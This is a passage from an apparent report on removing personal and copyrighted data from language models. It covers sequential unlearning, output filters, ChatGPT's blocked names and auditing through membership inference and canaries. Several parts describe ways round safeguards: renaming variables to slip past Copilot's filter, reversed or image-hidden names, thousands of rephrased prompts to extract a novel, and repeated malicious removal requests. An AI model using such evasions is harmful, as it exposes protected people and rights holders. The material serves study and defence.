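| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| O3 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

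FIT is the method that Xu and colleagues propose. It handles each request in three steps:

1. It compares the new text with everything removed before and skips passages that are merely repetitive. A second check keeps passages that affect the model's predictions noticeably, so that "My name is Bob" isn't skipped because the developer has already removed "My name is Alice".
2. It estimates how sensitive the model is to the text. It uses an aggressive unlearning method where the sensitivity is low and a cautious one where it is high.
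3. It finds the quarter of the model's layers that matter most for the text and changes only those.

The second step contributed most. Without it, the scores after 300 requests fell to 0.14 and 0.07. With all three steps, the model also kept its general abilities. It correctly answered 57.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 58.8% for the model trained without the removed items and 0% for the model after gradient ascent.

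FIT's score still fell from about 0.9 after 60 requests to about 0.7 after 300, and O3 scored higher over the first 120. Xu and colleagues also estimated the comparison model at intermediate points, because training one for each was impractical. A bigger drawback for a developer is that the first step requires a history of all the removed text, or at least of its numerical fingerprints. A company would have to keep a record of the treasurer's page to remove other people's pages safely.

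Xu and colleagues also warn of malicious requests. Someone could deliberately damage a model by sending many repetitive removal requests if the developer honoured each one separately.

### How these numbers compare with real demand

Xu and colleagues report that earlier studies of sequential unlearning in language models typically stopped at fewer than ten requests. At the rate of 1,000 requests a month assumed above for retraining, 300 would arrive in nine days. People have made more than 1,700 requests to leave The Stack and 40,000 direct opt-outs through Spawning, though not all of them would be entitled to a change in a model's weights.

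The gap is smaller when counting rounds instead of requests. A developer that processed removals monthly would need 24 rounds in two years, more than Dou and colleagues' ten but far fewer than 300. However, each round would contain about 1,000 people's data, while each request in the FIT experiment contained one short item. None of these experiments combined many rounds with large batches or used a model with more than 14 billion weights. Larger models may hold up better, since the 14-billion-weight model took longer to collapse under gradient ascent, but it had still collapsed by the 180th request.

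### How many deletions can a model absorb?

Experiments can't establish a general limit, but a theory exists for simple models. In *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), Ayush Sekhari and colleagues defined *deletion capacity* as the largest number of training items a method can remove while still meeting the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning and keeping the model's expected error on new data within a small fixed margin of the best possible.

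Their method applies the Hessian-based estimate described earlier to models whose loss has a single lowest point, and adds random noise to hide whatever error remains. If the developer removes m of n items, that error grows in proportion to (m/n)², so the noise has to grow equally fast. Every one of the model's d weights receives noise, which moves the weights as a whole by a distance proportional to √d × (m/n)². Keeping this distance below a fixed limit allows m to reach roughly

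n / d^(1/4).

Differential privacy also guarantees removal, but in general only for about n/√d items, where n is the number of training records and d is the number of weights. For a model with 10,000 weights trained on a million records, that is 10,000 deletions, compared with 100,000 under the previous formula, ignoring constants. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so it can't be used to calculate how many deletions a chatbot can handle.

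Sekhari and colleagues' formula covers a single removal of m items. If a developer repeats a method with an (ε, δ) guarantee, each round starts from a model that already differs slightly from a retrained one, and in the worst case the differences multiply. After k rounds, the limit on the ratio of probabilities is e^(kε) instead of e^ε. In the earlier example, where ε is 0.1, one round could raise the chance of producing a model that gives out the treasurer's address from 1% to about 1.1%. Twenty-four rounds could raise it to 11%, and after 47 the guarantee would allow any probability up to 100%. The method may do much better in practice, but the developer could no longer prove that it does.

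### When people leave because of what the model says

SISA trains a separate model on each random shard of the data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, by Varun Gupta and colleagues, explains why SISA's guarantee fails when people's removal requests depend on what the models produce.

In a system with 20 shards, the first shard's model might reproduce the pictures it was trained on, and every illustrator in that shard might notice and withdraw. The developer then deletes their pictures exactly as SISA prescribes, which leaves the first shard empty and the other 19 full. Retraining on the remaining pictures would have spread them across all 20 shards and would almost never have left one empty. The empty shard is therefore a trace of the illustrators who withdrew.

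The problem is that the developer reuses random choices that the published model has partly revealed. Gupta and colleagues restore a guarantee by applying differential privacy to those choices, so that the model's answers reveal little about them. Retraining from scratch with a new random division of the data would also solve the problem, but it means repeating all of the training. Ordinary chatbots have no guarantee to begin with, but tests of removal are still less reliable when requests depend on the model. Requests will cluster around whatever the model has memorised best, while researchers usually choose their forget sets at random.

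### When one removal exposes someone else

Removal can also reduce the privacy of people who made no request. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues trained image classifiers and used membership inference to find the pictures that were easiest to identify as training data. When they removed those pictures and retrained, other pictures that had been safe became easy to identify.

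Because the models were retrained, faulty unlearning can't explain the result. A picture is unusual only in relation to the others in the collection. If two similar pictures stand out slightly and one is removed, the model has fewer examples of that kind of picture to learn from and may store more details of the one that remains.

The experiment used image classifiers, and the effect may be weaker in a language model trained on trillions of tokens. But the effect means that a developer can't test its training data once, remove the items at greatest risk and consider the rest safe. The developer would have to test the remaining data again after each large removal.

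### Queueing, starting over and add-ons

The easiest way to reduce the number of rounds is to process requests in batches, which makes people wait. *ICCU* (2026) treats updating a model for every request as impractical and assumes that developers will collect requests and process them periodically. It also sets the useful standard that the final model shouldn't depend on the order in which requests arrived. With monthly rounds, a person waits up to a month plus the time needed for unlearning and testing, and an output filter could block the material in the meantime. The developer runs unlearning once a month, however many requests arrive.

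Queueing requests replaces many small forget sets with a few large ones, and larger sets did more harm to retained material in Lee and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues' method handled large sets better. Its overall score fell only from 0.826 to 0.812 when the size of a single removal grew from 200 to 800 questions.

A developer can avoid sequential unlearning by keeping the original weights and returning to them each month to remove everything requested so far. Errors from earlier rounds then can't build up, and old removals can't fade because the developer repeats them every time. Ren and colleagues mention this option, but Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider it unrealistic outside an experiment.

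Computing cost isn't the main obstacle to processing all the accumulated text each month. If every month brings the same amount of new text, the 24th round processes 24 times as much as the first, and two years of rounds take 12.5 times as much computing as removing only the new text each month. At the earlier estimate of $5 to remove one batch of news articles from a model with 7 billion weights, the two-year total is $1,500 instead of $120. Even a hundred times $1,500 is small compared with the cost of a training run. The delay is the same as for any monthly queue.

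The harder problem is that the developer must keep a copy of all the data that people have asked it to delete, along with the original weights that memorised that data, to repeat every removal. It would have to justify storing both under data protection law. The forget set also keeps growing until the next base model replaces the old one. After two years of such batches, it would reach 19 million tokens, nearly six times the largest set that Lee and colleagues tried.

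The third approach leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a small add-on for each request. In O3, which Chongyang Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, each add-on is a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of separately trained weights that runs alongside the frozen model. The adapter acts only when a detector finds that a user's prompt resembles the removed data. A new add-on doesn't overwrite earlier ones, and the developer can deploy it without waiting for a monthly round. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, O3 needed about half as much graphics memory as FIT and less than a sixth as much as ALKN.

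This approach adds work later, when people use the model, because the system has to store every adapter and check every prompt. Mistakes also become more likely as adapters accumulate. If each of 1,000 adapters had its own detector that wrongly reacted to one in 1,000 harmless prompts, and the errors were independent, about 63% of harmless prompts would trigger at least one detector. Xu and colleagues add that detectors become much less accurate when the removed and retained material overlap.

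More importantly for the treasurer, the address stays in the original weights. Deleting an O3 add-on therefore brings the data back, unlike deleting a FlexOlmo expert, which removes a contributor's data. Anyone who obtained the original weights could run them without the add-on, so a developer that publishes its model can't rely on this approach.

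## How far does an output filter satisfy a removal request?

An output filter requires no new training, so a developer can add one to a running product quickly and remove it if it causes problems.

### Where filters sit

Suppose a stranger asks a chatbot where the choir treasurer lives. The developer can try to prevent the answer at several points.

The easiest measure to add is a *system prompt*, the instructions a company places before every conversation. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, had an instruction not to violate copyright in books, news articles or song lyrics. Such an instruction covers every work at once. It isn't a filter, because nothing checks the answer, and it works only if the model recognises protected text and follows the instruction.

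A *prompt filter* refuses any user request that contains a listed name or phrase. Stability AI blocked prompts in this way during Getty's lawsuit. Such a filter is one of the few remedies for an illustrator who objects to imitations, since the developer can refuse any request that names the illustrator. It doesn't catch requests that describe the illustrator's style without the name, such as one for animals in rainwear with loose watercolour outlines.

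Other filters check the answer. *PLLuM* (2025), the technical report on a family of Polish language models, describes Guard, a program between the user and the model that checks requests and answers separately. If an answer fails, Guard can have the model correct it and then check the new version, or send a fixed reply instead. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a user may read the address before the check is complete.

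Software that detects personal data can mask every phone number or home address in an answer without needing a list of people to protect. It may miss a home described in words, such as "the last house before the mill". It also can't stop a model from combining harmless facts to reveal private information, as in the example of Lucy's Saturday in Washington.

### Why exact matching isn't enough

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter that runs while the model generates text. It checks whether each proposed token would complete a run of words on a blocklist. If so, the model has to choose a different token.

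MemFree stores the runs in a *Bloom filter*, a compact table of fingerprints. Checking against the table catches every listed run but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. For the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection, a table of every ten-token run took up 40.5 gigabytes, and a table of only the runs that occur more than once took up 1.6 gigabytes. A developer could therefore check answers against much of its training data, not just the works of people who have complained.

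In tests by Ippolito and colleagues, an output filter blocked every exact copy of training text, but the models still produced near-copies with spelling errors, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". When the filter blocks a token, the next most probable one is often a small variation, after which the model can return to the memorised passage. Even without a filter, counting close copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the number of memorised passages they found.

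A filter that matches short runs of tokens will block common phrases, but requiring a longer match lets more copying through. A ten-token filter would miss "14 Mill Lane", which is only a few tokens long, unless the answer also repeated the words around it.

### CoTaEval

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared instructions, filters and unlearning in a test called CoTaEval. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on news articles until it had memorised some of them. They then gave it the opening of each article and scored its continuation against the original on eight measures of similarity. They also asked it about facts in the articles, which a good takedown should leave available.

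The table shows most of the results. The *win rate* is how often a method's output was less similar to the original than that of another randomly chosen method. It compares the methods with each other and doesn't measure what share of copying they prevented.

| Method | Win rate | Facts from the removed articles | General knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
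| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Random noise in token scores | 28.9% | 3.3 | 14.7 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 27.9 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 64.1% | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 33.1 | 1.00 |

R-CAD looks up the blocklisted article closest to the user's request and runs the model twice, with and without that article in front of it. The score for each possible next token is then

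(1 + α) × score without the article − α × score with it,

where α is a positive setting. Tokens that the article makes more likely become less likely in the answer. The second run of the model explains why R-CAD nearly halves the speed.

The last three rows are unlearning methods. Two of them prevented copying best, but all three lost many of the facts. MemFree kept most of the facts but prevented copying only slightly better than no protection, again because it missed copied text when the model's output had different spelling and spacing.

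Wei and colleagues also tested models that received the articles from a search tool instead of memorising them. With the 7-billion-weight model, the system prompt had a win rate of 59.1% on news and MemFree 45.7%. With a 70-billion-weight model, the system prompt's win rate fell to 28.4% and MemFree's rose to 62.8%. An instruction that works on one model therefore may not work on another. The search test also shows an advantage of filters over unlearning, which can't affect text that a system has just fetched.

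### Newer methods

More recent models may follow copyright instructions better. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks such as building a website, where they could misuse other people's works. With a neutral request, Claude 4.5 Opus violated copyright in 38.3% of its website tasks. An instruction that mentioned intellectual property reduced this to 10.8%. However, the test concerned works the agents chose to use, not memorised text. The lower rate is also still high for a company that has promised a rights holder no violations.

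Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on five old novels. When they gave it passages from the books, an average of 26.3% of the text that came next appeared in its output in long, nearly word-for-word runs. They then tried two defences that leave the model's weights alone:

- *Contrastive decoding* uses a small second model trained on the same novels and subtracts its token scores from the main model's. Copying fell only to about 20%, because a rule that keeps the text fluent also limits how much the method can suppress. The developer has to keep a second model full of the protected text.
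- *Activation intervention* examines the model's activations before it writes anything and refuses if they resemble those that precede copying. Copying fell to 2.9%. But the system also refused 84% of questions about events in the novels and 16% of simple factual questions that it should have answered.

Activation intervention mostly detected that a question concerned one of the books. Human judges saw a risk of copying in 48% of the undefended model's answers about the plots and 28% with the weaker setting of contrastive decoding. With activation intervention the figure was 8%, but nearly all of those answers were refusals. Alshehyari and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a way to block close paraphrase without also blocking ordinary discussion of a book.

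These two defences need the protected works in advance. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid this by pairing the main model with a "safe" one trained only on public domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the system combines their probabilities in proportion to

p_safe^a × p_main^(1−a),

and chooses the smallest a between 0 and 1 that keeps the result close enough to the safe model. Over a whole answer, the KL divergence from the safe model can't exceed a fixed budget K. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the main model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B, it multiplied the cost of an answer by about 1.1.

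That overhead stays the same however many authors complain, which isn't true of any blocklist. The mathematical guarantee is much stronger for long passages than for short facts, though. Suppose K is 10. If the safe model would produce a certain passage once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, the combined model can produce it at most about 9% of the time. If the safe model would guess the treasurer's address once in a million attempts, the limit is about 76%. These are worst cases, but a developer couldn't offer the treasurer a 76% limit as protection. The safe model may also have trained on the address, since openly licensed pages can contain personal data.

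### GitHub Copilot

Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, has the best-documented matching filter in commercial use. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) dates the filter to June 2022 and describes it as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces. According to GitHub's current documentation, the filter compares each suggestion and its surrounding code with an index of every public repository on the site. Fewer than 1% of suggestions match. Programmers whose code is in the index don't have to file a request.

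Ippolito and colleagues found the filter easy to get around, even without malicious prompts. With blocking switched on, they gave Copilot the opening of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, and Copilot correctly stopped before completing the function. When they gave the variables French names, Copilot produced the rest of the function, also with French names. It also produced the whole function when the prompt began with a comment mark from another programming language.

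The filter's index also doesn't cover private repositories or code on other sites, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. If a programmer deletes a repository to stop others from using it, the next index may omit that code. The programmer could then lose the filter's protection, while the model keeps whatever it has memorised.

The customer chooses whether to block matches or see them with a link to the source. GitHub promised to cover certain legal claims against customers who used the filter to block matches, and later extended that promise to customers who used the links. But GitHub's autonomous coding agent doesn't support blocking, according to *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Even if a customer has chosen to block matches, the agent uses the code and records the match in a log. A filter is part of a particular product, so a company that builds a new product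 on the same kind of model has to add the filter again.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how the chatbot would begin an answer, delete it and display an error message. 404 Media reported that asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result, which suggests that the filter checked answers as well as prompts.

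Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. None of them caused an error in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies use its models. The block was therefore part of ChatGPT and didn't cover chatbots that other companies built on the API.

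Hood's case was probably the first. ChatGPT had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him. *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) quotes him as saying it was "rather chilling" to be falsely named and then "effectively erased".

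The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Zittrain, who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, said he had never asked for a block. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to delete ChatGPT's data about him, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. OpenAI commented only on "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It lifted that block about a week after users began discussing it.

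The block affected everyone called David Mayer. For example, a teacher couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list that included the name, according to Ars Technica. A similar mistake had already affected one David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester. He had trouble with travel and bank payments for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias.

Blocked names also let strangers interfere with ChatGPT. The engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica suggested that a website could add a blocked name to its pages to keep ChatGPT from processing them.

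### When the list grows

If each entry on a blocklist wrongly matches a share e of all answers, and the errors are independent, n entries affect a share of 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million per entry, the results are:

| Entries | Answers wrongly affected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

At the 1,000 requests a month assumed earlier, a list with one entry per request would take more than eight years to reach 100,000 entries. If each request needs ten entries, to cover different spellings of a name and ways of writing an address, it would take ten months. In practice, error rates also vary between entries. A rare surname may cause no errors, while a common full name may match far more than one answer in a million.

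A Bloom filter needs only about 29 bits per entry to keep its accidental matches to one in a million for the whole list, however long the list becomes. But more computing power doesn't prevent errors with namesakes, because the text really does match the entry, even though it refers to a different person. Long passages of a novel almost never match other text by chance, so a list of books can grow much further than a list of people before wrong matches become a problem.

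The developer could block an address only when it appears with the treasurer's name. If the name and the address each appeared wrongly in one answer in 10,000, independently, both would appear in one in 100 million. With 100,000 such pairs, 0.1% of answers would be affected. But the filter would have to check the whole conversation, because otherwise a user could mention the name in one message and get the address alone in the reply to the next.

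A developer can also delete entries once a new model trained without the data is in use. In the earlier example of a developer that trains a new base model every year, at most 15 months of requests would be waiting for such a model. If each request needed one entry, the list would never exceed 15,000 entries and would affect about 1.5% of answers. However, the developer could delete an entry only if the chatbot's search tool couldn't find the same address on the web.

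### General rules or a list of objectors

CNIL prefers general rules to a "blacklist" of objectors. Under these rules, software would detect names and other identifying details and replace them with neutral labels wherever a product has no reason to output personal data. One rule then protects both people who have objected and people who have never heard of the company, and it doesn't grow with the number of requests.

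A list is also sensitive because it records the treasurer's address and that the treasurer wanted it hidden. Storing scrambled codes instead of the addresses would help only a little, because a thief could compute the code for every address in the town and look for matches.

The filter can even reveal who is on the list. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about each member of the choir and gets an error only for the treasurer. The error suggests that the treasurer has objected. ChatGPT users found six blocked names by this kind of trial and error. CNIL therefore asks developers who do use a list to keep it secure and to assess how much the filter makes membership inference easier.

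General rules can also block legitimate answers. A chatbot that masks every address can't tell a tourist where a museum is, and software that recognises addresses may not be able to distinguish a museum's from a treasurer's. The rule could exempt businesses and public bodies, but the software might misclassify the choir's contact page as belonging to one. General rules are little help against a false story about a named person. A rule strict enough to stop the story about Hood would block most biographies, so the developer has to target the specific claim or name.

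### Preventing harm or deleting data

An output filter can prevent the harm most requesters fear. It can be in place sooner than any training run could finish, and it works even when the answer comes from a live web page or a lucky guess. For copyright requests, a filter can block the wording of an article and leave the facts available, while the unlearning methods in CoTaEval removed many of the facts along with the wording. The developer can also undo a filter if the removal turns out to be a mistake, as with David Mayer.

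The case against filters is that the data remain in the model, so a filter has to work every time. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 altered versions of a request before Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to continue the first *Harry Potter* book, and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. A filter that stops 99.9% of such attempts would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in 5,179 tries. Ahmed and colleagues reported the procedure to the companies in September 2025, and three months later it still worked on some of the systems. Few of the filters described here would meet CNIL's condition that users can't get around them.

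A filter also doesn't help someone who objects to the use of their work or data rather than its disclosure. The illustrator's fox still helps the model draw other foxes. Someone who complains of a false statement may want it corrected, not just blocked. The UK's ICO notes that a developer's overriding interest can justify refusing a request for erasure, but not a request to correct data that the person can prove are inaccurate.

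How much these objections matter depends largely on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them private, filters its own products and the API, and excludes the choir's page from the next base model, the treasurer has a reasonable temporary remedy. The same steps wouldn't be enough for a publisher in a jurisdiction where courts treat a memorised novel as a copy.

If the developer has published the weights, the filter isn't part of what people download. CNIL expects the developer to give companies that deploy the model the means to filter its output themselves, and a licence can require them to do so. Neither would stop someone who downloads the weights to find the treasurer's address.

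## How can anyone check that a removal was made?

Suppose the developer tells the choir treasurer that it has removed the home address. This could mean that it deleted the address from its training dataset, that the model's weights no longer depend on the address, or that the chatbot no longer gives it out. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The table shows who could check each claim for each remedy, and what they would need.

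| Remedy | The dataset no longer contains the data | The weights no longer depend on the data | The system no longer outputs the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective exclusion | An auditor with the next dataset can check | Existing models don't change | Existing outputs don't change |
| Retraining | An auditor with the new dataset can check | An auditor with the dataset, code and training logs can check the procedure | Any user can look for failures |
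| Approximate unlearning | The developer must delete the data separately | An auditor with the weights can find failures but can't prove success | Any user can look for failures |
| Output filter | The developer must delete the data separately | The weights don't change | Any user of the filtered product can look for failures |

### Checking the dataset

A developer can document a dataset with a *manifest*, a list of every item with its source and its *hash*. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Unlike a content fingerprint, it changes completely if a single character in the file changes. The developer can also publish a hash of the whole manifest before training. An auditor who later receives the manifest computes its hash again, and if it matches the published one, nobody has edited the list since then.

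The auditor can then look up the choir's page by its web address. The auditor should also search the text for "14 Mill Lane", because the manifest won't show that twenty directories list the same street address.

This check shows only that one dataset doesn't contain the page. The developer may still have another copy, perhaps on a backup disk or in synthetic text that an older model generated. The check also doesn't test models that the developer trained before the deletion.

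### Why the weights can't settle it

An auditor may not be able to tell whether a model still depends on the choir's page by comparing its weights with those of a model trained without the page. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights, apart from small computer rounding differences.

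This is possible because each training step uses an average over a batch of items. If the steps from single items have variance σ², the average over b items has variance σ²/b. The steps from two random batches therefore become more alike as the batches grow, and quadrupling the batch size halves the typical difference. With large enough batches, a developer can usually find one that omits the record but moves the weights almost exactly as the original batch did.

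Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took training steps that had used a particular image and searched for substitute batches without it. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the originals by a total distance of about a millionth. The experiment didn't cover language models. Substitutes may be harder to find for records that push the weights in an unusual direction, and models are also likely to memorise such records.

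If the same weights can result from training with or without a record, inspecting them can't show whether the record was used. For the same reason, Thudi and colleagues reject definitions of unlearning that only require the final weights to be close to those of a retrained model. The definition based on ε and δ avoids this problem because it applies to the procedure, but someone still has to check that the developer followed that procedure.

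The weights can still provide evidence against a developer. If their hash is the same before and after a claimed unlearning run, the run did not change them. An auditor may also recover the supposedly removed data, as Hu and colleagues did with postcodes. They argue that outside auditors need access to a model's internals because questioning it through a chat window is far from adequate.

### Proving the procedure

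To show that it retrained a model without the choir's page, a developer would need to give an auditor at least:

- the manifest, the hash published before training, and the data itself
- the training code, settings and starting weights
- a log of the run, with regular checkpoints and a record of the batch used at each step
- a hash of the finished weights, so that the auditor can confirm that the product uses this model.

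The auditor can then reproduce parts of the run. Starting from one checkpoint, the auditor trains on the logged batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept small differences between the two.

Researchers developed this kind of log, called *proof of learning*, to show that a company had trained a model itself and hadn't stolen it. It is less reliable as proof of removal. A thief has only the finished model and would have to invent the whole log, but the developer has the genuine log and can replace only the batches that contained the record, using substitutes that produce nearly the same training steps. The altered log passes the check even though the developer never retrained the model.

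An auditor could make a removal much harder to fake by randomly choosing the order of the data before retraining begins, so that the developer can't select convenient batches afterwards. Thudi and colleagues suggest *verifiable computation*, in which a computer produces a mathematical proof that it ran a particular calculation on particular data. They add that the auditor would also need to control where the data came from, and they leave the details to future research.

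Repeating a whole training run to check it takes as much computation as the run itself. Repeating a random 1% of the steps takes much less, but if the choir's page appeared in only one step, the auditor would have a 1% chance of repeating that step. Thudi and colleagues expect verification to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator those users trust could pay for it.

### A 2026 audit of unlearning methods

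An auditor can also test whether an unlearning method works at all before anyone relies on it. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, designed a test that sets aside a pool of data batches and repeats these steps over many runs:

1. The auditor chooses half of the pool at random and trains a model on it, together with the retain set.
2. The auditor uses the unlearning method to remove the chosen half.
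3. From the resulting model, the auditor guesses which batches it had trained on, skipping the uncertain ones.

If the method leaves no trace, about half of the guesses will be right. A higher success rate proves, to a chosen level of confidence, that the method's ε is above a certain value. The auditor must be able to run the training and unlearning programs repeatedly and must know the starting weights and the order of the data, but doesn't need to see any later weights.

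For two methods with a mathematical guarantee, the test found only very small values of ε, consistent with what their designers had promised. For methods without one, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, the test often showed that ε was above 50. At that level, the definition allows a result to be about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely after unlearning than after retraining, so it offers no protection. One of the two methods with a guarantee was also a form of further training, but with added noise.

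A low value means only that this test found no failure. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used small tasks, based on a standard collection of images in 100 categories and the works of Shakespeare. No developer could afford to train a leading model repeatedly for an audit. A regulator could still use the test to reject methods that fail on small models. To approve a removal, the regulator would also need evidence that the developer had applied the tested method to the model in its product.

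### Membership inference

Membership inference requires less cooperation from the developer because it starts from a finished model. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used it on classifiers trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. They trained a second model to tell from a classifier's predictions on a record whether that record was in its training data. One of their datasets contained hospital discharges, where being in the data reveals that someone was a patient.

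Stronger versions use *reference models*. The tester trains many models similar to the one in question, about half of them with the record and half without it, and measures the record's loss in each. The result is a ratio:

probability of the observed loss if the model trained on the record ÷ probability of that loss if it didn't.

A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the record.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well this works on language models (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They measured success by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. For models of 10 million to 1 billion weights trained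 in the usual way, with one pass over the data, AUC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70. It reached 0.80 for one model after ten passes.

The verdicts on single records were even less dependable. Many were close to random and could change if the researchers trained the model on the same data in a different order. Among the 1,000 records that the test rated most likely to be training data, 287 weren't. Of the 713 that were, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A positive result therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot is likely to reveal the record.

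Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models in most of their tests. At $50 million each, the cost of the model in the earlier example, the set would cost $6.4 billion, although the tester could reuse it for many records. Cheaper tests without reference models often do no better than chance on language models.

### Ten thousand removals

Suppose a developer reports 10,000 removals but failed to carry out 500 of them. An auditor has a test that catches 10% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successful removals.

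| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not removed | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Removed | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 145 | 9,855 | 10,000 |

The test flags 145 records, but only 50 of them, about a third, are real failures. It misses the other 450 failures. If the treasurer's record is not flagged, the chance that the developer failed to remove it falls only from 5% to 4.6%, so the test gives individual requesters almost no reassurance.

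It is more useful for judging the developer's work as a whole. If every removal had succeeded, the auditor would expect about 100 flags, give or take about 10, provided the errors were independent. A total of 145 is strong evidence that some removals failed, though the auditor can't tell which ones. The auditor can estimate the number of failures by dividing the 45 extra flags by 0.09, the difference between the two detection rates, which gives 500.

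This calculation only works if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 1.45% instead of 1%, the test would produce 145 flags even if the developer had carried out every removal.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can measure this rate for a large commercial model. The tester would have to train the same model many times without the record, but outsiders don't know the full dataset or the training method and couldn't afford the runs. Some researchers instead compare the record with newer text that the model can't have trained on. But the test may then be detecting the age of the text, since pages written in 2022 and 2026 mention different events.

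Unpublished drafts aren't a safe comparison either, because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still rate "Harry Potter" as the more likely name because it appears in reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. Similarly, a model retrained without the choir's page may still assign a high probability to the treasurer's address because it appears in an online directory. The test would then give a positive result even though the developer had removed the page as promised.

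### Planted markers

A *marker*, or canary, is a made-up string that someone adds to a document so that they can test for it later. Zhang and colleagues show that choosing the marker at random makes it possible to know the test's false-alarm rate.

For example, the choir's webmaster could pick a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the page's code, where crawlers will see it but visitors won't. After the developer trains its model, a tester draws another 9,999 numbers at random and measures the model's loss on all 10,000. If the model never trained on the hidden number, that number is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of being among the 100 with the lowest loss and a 0.01% chance of being first. In general, the chance that a hidden marker has one of the k lowest losses among N candidates by accident is at most k/N, whatever the model or its other training data.

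The tester can repeat this after a removal. If a marker that used to rank first falls to the middle, the model probably depends on it less. A drop to the bottom would be suspicious, like the unnaturally improbable postcodes that Hu and colleagues found.

Someone has to plant the marker before a crawler collects the page, so this approach can't help the treasurer with an existing model. Measuring the loss also requires the model's token probabilities, which most chatbots don't show. Finally, the model has to learn the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) added markers to books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. Long markers repeated many times gave an AUC of 0.75, which is higher than existing tests gave on the same model but still leaves much uncertainty about a single book.

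When developers remove duplicates from training data, they can also delete repeated markers by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes markers that vary slightly from one copy to the next. These survive even aggressive cleaning, but the paper acknowledges that a determined developer could find and remove them. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes markers that influence which topics a model raises. Tests using these markers had an AUC above 0.86 even after the whole document had been paraphrased.

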